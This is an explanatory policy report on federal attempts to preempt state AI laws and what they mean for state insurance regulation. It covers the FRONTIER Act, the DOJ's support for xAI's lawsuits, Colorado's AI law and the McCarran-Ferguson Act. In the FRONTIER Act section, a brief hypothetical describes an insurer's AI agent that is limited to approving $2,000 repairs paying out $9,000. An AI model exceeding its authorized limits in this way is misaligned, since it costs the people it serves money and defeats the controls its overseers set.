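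xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's general AI law, which would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including disparate impact. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing that the law "effectively requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build models. It compared this to the race-conscious college admissions that the Supreme Court rejected in 2023. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled.

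In August the Justice Department also supported xAI in a suit over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case challenges an insurance department's rule.

The Colorado argument could easily apply to insurance, however. The insurer in the example has to estimate its customers' race while building the model that produces the $550 and $650 prices, and it changes its prices because of a racial effect. The Justice Department could call that racial discrimination. The state's best answer is that every driver with the same score pays the same price, and that the insurer uses race only to keep the score from acting as a proxy for race. This defense would not work for a rule that required equal average premiums for each group. When the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, it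 warned that racial targets and quotas could raise harder constitutional questions.

In the first step of New York's 2024 letter to insurers, the insurer only measures whether a model has a disproportionate effect, which a state can defend fairly easily. The step in which the insurer is to adopt a less discriminatory alternative is more vulnerable to challenge, because race then influences what customers pay.

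A 1964 civil rights statute lets the attorney general join an equal protection case that someone else has started. In insurance, the obvious plaintiff is an insurer, but it would have to sue the department that reviews its rates and can examine its books, so a trade association might be more willing to bring the case.

### From a broad ban to frontier models

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Trump wanted Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Recommendations have no legal force, so there was not yet a federal law to which the 1945 Act could apply. A federal law that preempted only state laws on developers' liability would also leave most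 insurance regulation in place, because that regulation imposes duties on insurers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. It would have blocked, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. States would largely have kept their power over the use of AI, according to *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the think tank American Action Forum. The sponsors aimed the draft mainly at developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Its requirements would not apply to most companies that merely use AI, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

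Insurers are hard to classify because many develop the models they use. A state rule against unfair prices concerns use, but a rule requiring an insurer to document how it built and tested its pricing model also concerns development. If the draft's definitions covered ordinary pricing models, a state might have had to stop requesting those documents under an AI-specific rule. It could still have requested them under its rate-filing statutes, because the draft preempted only laws "specifically targeting" AI model development, according to the sponsor's summary, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The 1945 Act would then have protected AI rules that a legislature wrote for insurers, though perhaps not a bulletin.

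House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the sponsors turned one part of the draft into a bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. It would preempt much less than the 2025 moratorium. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reporting. The sponsors were targeting frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations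 to train, and a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An insurer's pricing formula is unlikely to approach either threshold.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) leaves unclear whether it would preempt some state insurance rules on AI incidents. It defines a developer as any entity that builds or owns an AI model, even for internal use, unless the entity only deploys the model. An auto insurer that builds its own claims model would therefore be a developer. The preemption clauses in the disclosure and audit sections are tied to catastrophic risk, but the one in the incident reporting section covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," with examples that include the material failure of a safety mitigation.

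Suppose a state requires insurers to report any failure of a control on an AI agent within ten days. An agent authorized to approve repairs of up to $2,000 pays out $9,000, and the insurer argues that the FRONTIER Act lets it withhold the report. The state could reply that the section's heading refers to frontier AI and that the sponsors had frontier-safety laws in mind. It could also rely on the 1945 Act, since the preemption section does not mention insurance. The state would probably win, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding "frontier" to the definition of a covered model.

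The bill also preserves generally applicable laws and state regulation of companies that deploy or use AI. The second exception does not let states impose duties on developers for training or evaluating models, so it could be of limited help to insurance regulators if a court read "developer" broadly.

The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's record, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action by early September. On November 19, Trahan published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption," which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal bill does. Any bill that has not passed will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control the House.

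### Where each effort stands

| Attempt | Effect on state insurance rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, House version | Insurance statutes probably survive; general AI laws do not | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | The same, if the ban is general | Congress passed the bill without it |
| Justice Department lawsuits | The 1945 Act blocks most preemption and commerce claims but not equal protection claims | Two known cases, neither about an insurance rule |
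| Commerce Department list and grant conditions | The 1945 Act probably gives little protection | List unpublished as of mid-July |
| FTC policy statement | None where the state regulates the practice | Proposed in July; EPIC, a privacy group, filed objections |
| White House framework, March 2026 | None without a statute | Congress has not enacted it |
| Three-year freeze on state rules for AI development | Rules on use stand; statutes on insurers' own models probably survive | Discussion draft only |
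| FRONTIER Act | Almost none, apart from doubts about incident reports | In committee; sponsors are rewriting it |

Neither the 2025 moratorium nor the preemption section of the FRONTIER Act mentions insurance, and neither lawsuit challenges an insurance rule. Commerce may have singled one out in its list.

### Whether a bulletin counts as a law

The 1945 Act protects a "law enacted by any State," and the NAIC model bulletin has a weak claim to that protection because it only interprets older statutes. A court could easily conclude that the bulletin describes enacted law but is not itself enacted law.

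Losing the bulletin would have a limited effect, because legislatures plainly enacted the trade practices and examination statutes behind it to regulate insurance. Departments would lose an agreed description of a good AI program, and insurers would be somewhat less certain about what examiners want.

A federal ban may also not cover a bulletin, because a bulletin is not binding. The House moratorium covered a state's "law or regulation," so a department could have argued that a bulletin was neither. The FRONTIER Act's wording is broader ("law, regulation, order, or other requirement"), but the NAIC designed the bulletin so that it would not require anything. If a state rewrote the bulletin as a regulation, a federal ban would more clearly cover it, but it would also have a much better claim to protection under the 1945 Act.

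### Colorado's general AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed a general AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, which covered "high-risk" uses of AI in employment, housing, credit, health care and insurance. It left the regulation of insurers mostly to the insurance commissioner, because an insurer subject to the state's 2021 insurance law and the rules under it counted as complying. Companies that sold AI systems to insurers could qualify in the same way.

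Colorado's legislature postponed the law until June 30, 2026, and then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements." According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), the FTC's July proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination although the state had already repealed it.

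The replacement law's treatment of insurers is less clear. If it keeps the old arrangement, a federal ban on general AI laws would change little for insurance customers in Colorado, because the insurance commissioner's rules would remain. If it applies to insurers directly, the federal ban could override its notice requirement, because Colorado would have trouble arguing that it enacted a law covering employers, landlords and insurers "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance."

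Colorado's insurance regulation requires life, auto and health insurers that use external data to give customers useful information about an adverse decision, but it doesn't cover home insurance. If a federal ban on state AI laws left that regulation in place, homeowners could lose a notice that drivers would keep.

A state can reduce the risk of federal override by putting the insurance duties in its insurance code and having the insurance commissioner enforce them. A separate insurance chapter in a general AI law might also work, because the Supreme Court protected the insurance part of Ohio's rules on insolvent insurers while letting federal law override the rest. A general AI law that only lists insurance in a definition probably would not be protected.

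### Model vendors

Insurers buy many of their models. A state that wants information from a vendor has to explain why a software company, which may sell the same score to banks and landlords, is in the business of insurance. States have precedents in their rating laws, which have long provided for licensing advisory organizations that collect claims data and prepare estimates insurers use in their rates.

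The purpose of the rule matters too. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that Arizona was not regulating the business of insurance when it protected insurance companies' shareholders in a merger, and contrasted this with laws that protect policyholders. A vendor rule should therefore be safer if the state justifies it by its effect on what customers pay or whether insurers cover their claims. A rule about how a vendor treats its own employees or investors would be hard to defend.

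State rules are harder to challenge when they put the duty on the insurer. Under the NAIC's July 2026 draft, a state could bar insurers from using a product whose vendor withholds information. Such a ban regulates how insurers set prices, and the FRONTIER Act also preserves state rules on companies that use AI. A fine on the vendor itself would be much easier to challenge.

### Grant conditions

Most of the 1945 Act's protection applies only when federal and state law conflict. A grant condition creates no such conflict, because a state can refuse the money and keep its law. The order concerns "non-deployment" funds, the money not needed to build networks, from a broadband program that Congress created in 2021.

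A state with a $30 billion annual budget that lost $150 million in broadband money would lose 0.5% of one year's spending. In 1987, the Supreme Court upheld a condition of about that size, which withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age under 21. In 2012, it struck down a much larger one, under which states that refused to expand Medicaid could have lost more than 10% of their budgets. Based on size alone, the broadband condition would probably survive.

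The states have better arguments about authority. Congress, not the president, attaches conditions to grants, and it has to state them clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. A condition also has to relate to the purpose of the money, and a rule on auto insurers' use of credit scores has little to do with internet access. The 1945 Act may still help here because it bars courts from construing an act of Congress to impair state insurance law. A state could argue that a court should therefore not read a vague broadband statute as allowing Commerce to demand that states suspend insurance rules.

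Federal pressure may still work without a legal victory. A governor who wants the federal money can ask the legislature to repeal a rule or ask an appointed insurance commissioner not to enforce it. Elected commissioners can refuse more easily. Either way, insurance customers would probably hear less about the decision than about a federal statute.

### When Congress names insurance

Congress can take over any part of insurance regulation by writing a statute about it, and it has done so repeatedly.

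| Federal statute | What it did to state insurance law |
|---|---|
| Liability Risk Retention Act, 1986 | Let businesses form insurance groups that operate nationally, mostly under one state's rules |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, 1996 | Set minimum standards for health insurance, and let states go further in most areas |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 1999 | Gave states three years to simplify agent licensing across state lines or face a national licensing body |
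| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, 2002 | Voided existing terrorism exclusions and suspended prior approval of terrorism insurance rates until the end of 2003 |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Gave the customer's home state sole authority over some specialty insurance |

The 2002 act is the closest model for a federal ban on state review of algorithms. Congress could bar states from requiring prior approval of a rate because an insurer used AI to calculate it. That provision would specifically relate to insurance, so the 1945 Act would not protect conflicting state laws.

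Congress could take a less drastic approach, modeled on the 1999 act, by giving states a deadline for adopting one testing standard for insurers' models. Under that act, enough states changed their licensing laws in time to prevent the creation of the national body. A deadline might produce more uniformity than a ban and would leave state insurance departments in charge.

Health insurance has already operated under a federal floor like the one Trahan now proposes. A floor is simple to apply when a state rule clearly protects consumers more, as a shorter deadline for deciding claims does. It is harder to apply to pricing. If the federal standard let insurers use credit scores and a state banned them, the state's rule would help drivers with poor scores and raise premiums for those with good ones. To rule on whether the ban is "more protective," a court would have to decide which drivers it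 is meant to protect.

Congress has practical reasons to leave insurance out of a general AI bill. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its committees on energy and commerce and on science. A bill that rewrote insurance regulation would normally also go to the financial services committee, and every state's insurance commissioner would have reason to lobby against it.

### The argument for a national standard

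Supporters of preemption point out that a company can build a model once and sell it everywhere. The American Action Forum reports their view that consistent national standards support innovation and reduce fragmentation. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that states are still passing AI bills, though narrower ones than before, while Congress stalls. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) wrote that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, described state regulation as expanding with support from both parties.

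In insurance, the cost of answering each state's questions separately falls most heavily on small vendors. Suppose a risk score costs $3 million to build, and answering each state's questions about it costs $40,000. Selling in forty states would add $1.6 million, which a large vendor could spread over hundreds of insurers but a new one might have to spread over three. The NAIC's plan for a shared vendor registry amounts to an admission that answering the same questions dozens of times is wasteful.

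In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who defended the moratorium, drew on legal writing about the limits of state power over a national market. Large states can in effect set the rules for everyone, because few companies want to build a separate product for California. This is a serious argument about general-purpose AI, but Congress answered it for insurance in 1945, when it chose state regulation knowing that insurers operate nationally. Insurers already set different prices and file different forms in every state.

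No federal proposal would give insurers a uniform rule. The White House asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking agency, and the FTC can't regulate insurers where states do. If a moratorium had removed state AI rules, an insurer would still have had to file its rates in each state under the general rating laws, and no federal regulator would have replaced the protections its customers lost. Compliance costs are therefore a better argument for a common standard for testing and documentation than for a ban on state AI rules.

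### The argument for state authority

The NAIC told Congress that a moratorium would disrupt commissioners' existing reviews of pricing models as insurers increase their use of predictive models. It added that legal uncertainty could raise insurers' risk and delay investment, an argument directed at lawmakers who worry more about business than about discrimination.

In NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026), adopted on April 19, state legislators called Trump's order "constitutionally questionable" and argued that states keep their authority over insurers' AI until Congress passes a law specifically about insurance. That is broadly right about general federal statutes, but it leaves out the Equal Protection Clause, which the Justice Department has already relied on. The resolution also cites the Dodd-Frank Act as a recent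 affirmation of state authority, although Congress used the same act to override some state rules on specialty insurance.

Consumer and privacy groups object mainly to the lack of a federal replacement. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, argues that a president cannot eliminate state laws, and EPIC told the FTC that the agency cannot preempt them either. Opponents of the June draft warned that it could block state protections before Congress created stronger ones, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

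In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework on AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Federal regulation of frontier models would fit well with state regulation of how insurers use them. For example, the federal government would hold a California developer accountable for the risk of a cyberattack, while Ohio would regulate an Ohio insurer's claims decisions.

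The weakest part of the states' case against preemption is their own record. Colorado has had a law against discriminatory insurance models since 2021 but still has no required test. By May 2026, 22 states had neither adopted the NAIC bulletin nor issued similar rules. Supporters of preemption can reasonably ask how much protection a federal ban would remove in those places. State insurance departments can answer that their older statutes apply in every state, but they have published little evidence of using them against algorithms.

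### Why insurers are divided

Insurers complain about state AI rules, but many benefit from the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Farmers used it to defeat a fair-housing suit over its credit scoring, which Texas law allowed. Because states regulate insurance, the Act also bars the FTC from regulating most insurance practices and exempts much of the business from federal antitrust law. An insurer that supports a broad federal override of state authority puts those advantages at some risk.

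A moratorium, if enacted, could also have narrowed insurers' antitrust exemption, which applies only to the extent that state law regulates their business. For example, if ten insurers bought prices from the same vendor's model and a federal ban stopped states from supervising such models, a plaintiff could argue that state law no longer regulated the arrangement and that the Sherman Act therefore applied. The insurers would reply that general rating laws still covered their prices.

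Health insurers have less to lose from a federal override of state AI laws than other insurers do. Federal law already keeps states from regulating self-funded employer plans and Medicare Advantage, so a large health insurer follows federal rules for much of its business, and state limits on automated denials add a second set of rules for the rest. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has argued for less state regulation of AI.

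The savings from a common federal standard would also depend on an insurer's size. A national auto insurer regulated by forty state insurance departments would save the most if Congress wrote such a standard. A small insurer operating in two states has little duplicated work to avoid, and its managers may know the commissioner who regulates it. For that insurer, a new federal authority could mean another regulator.
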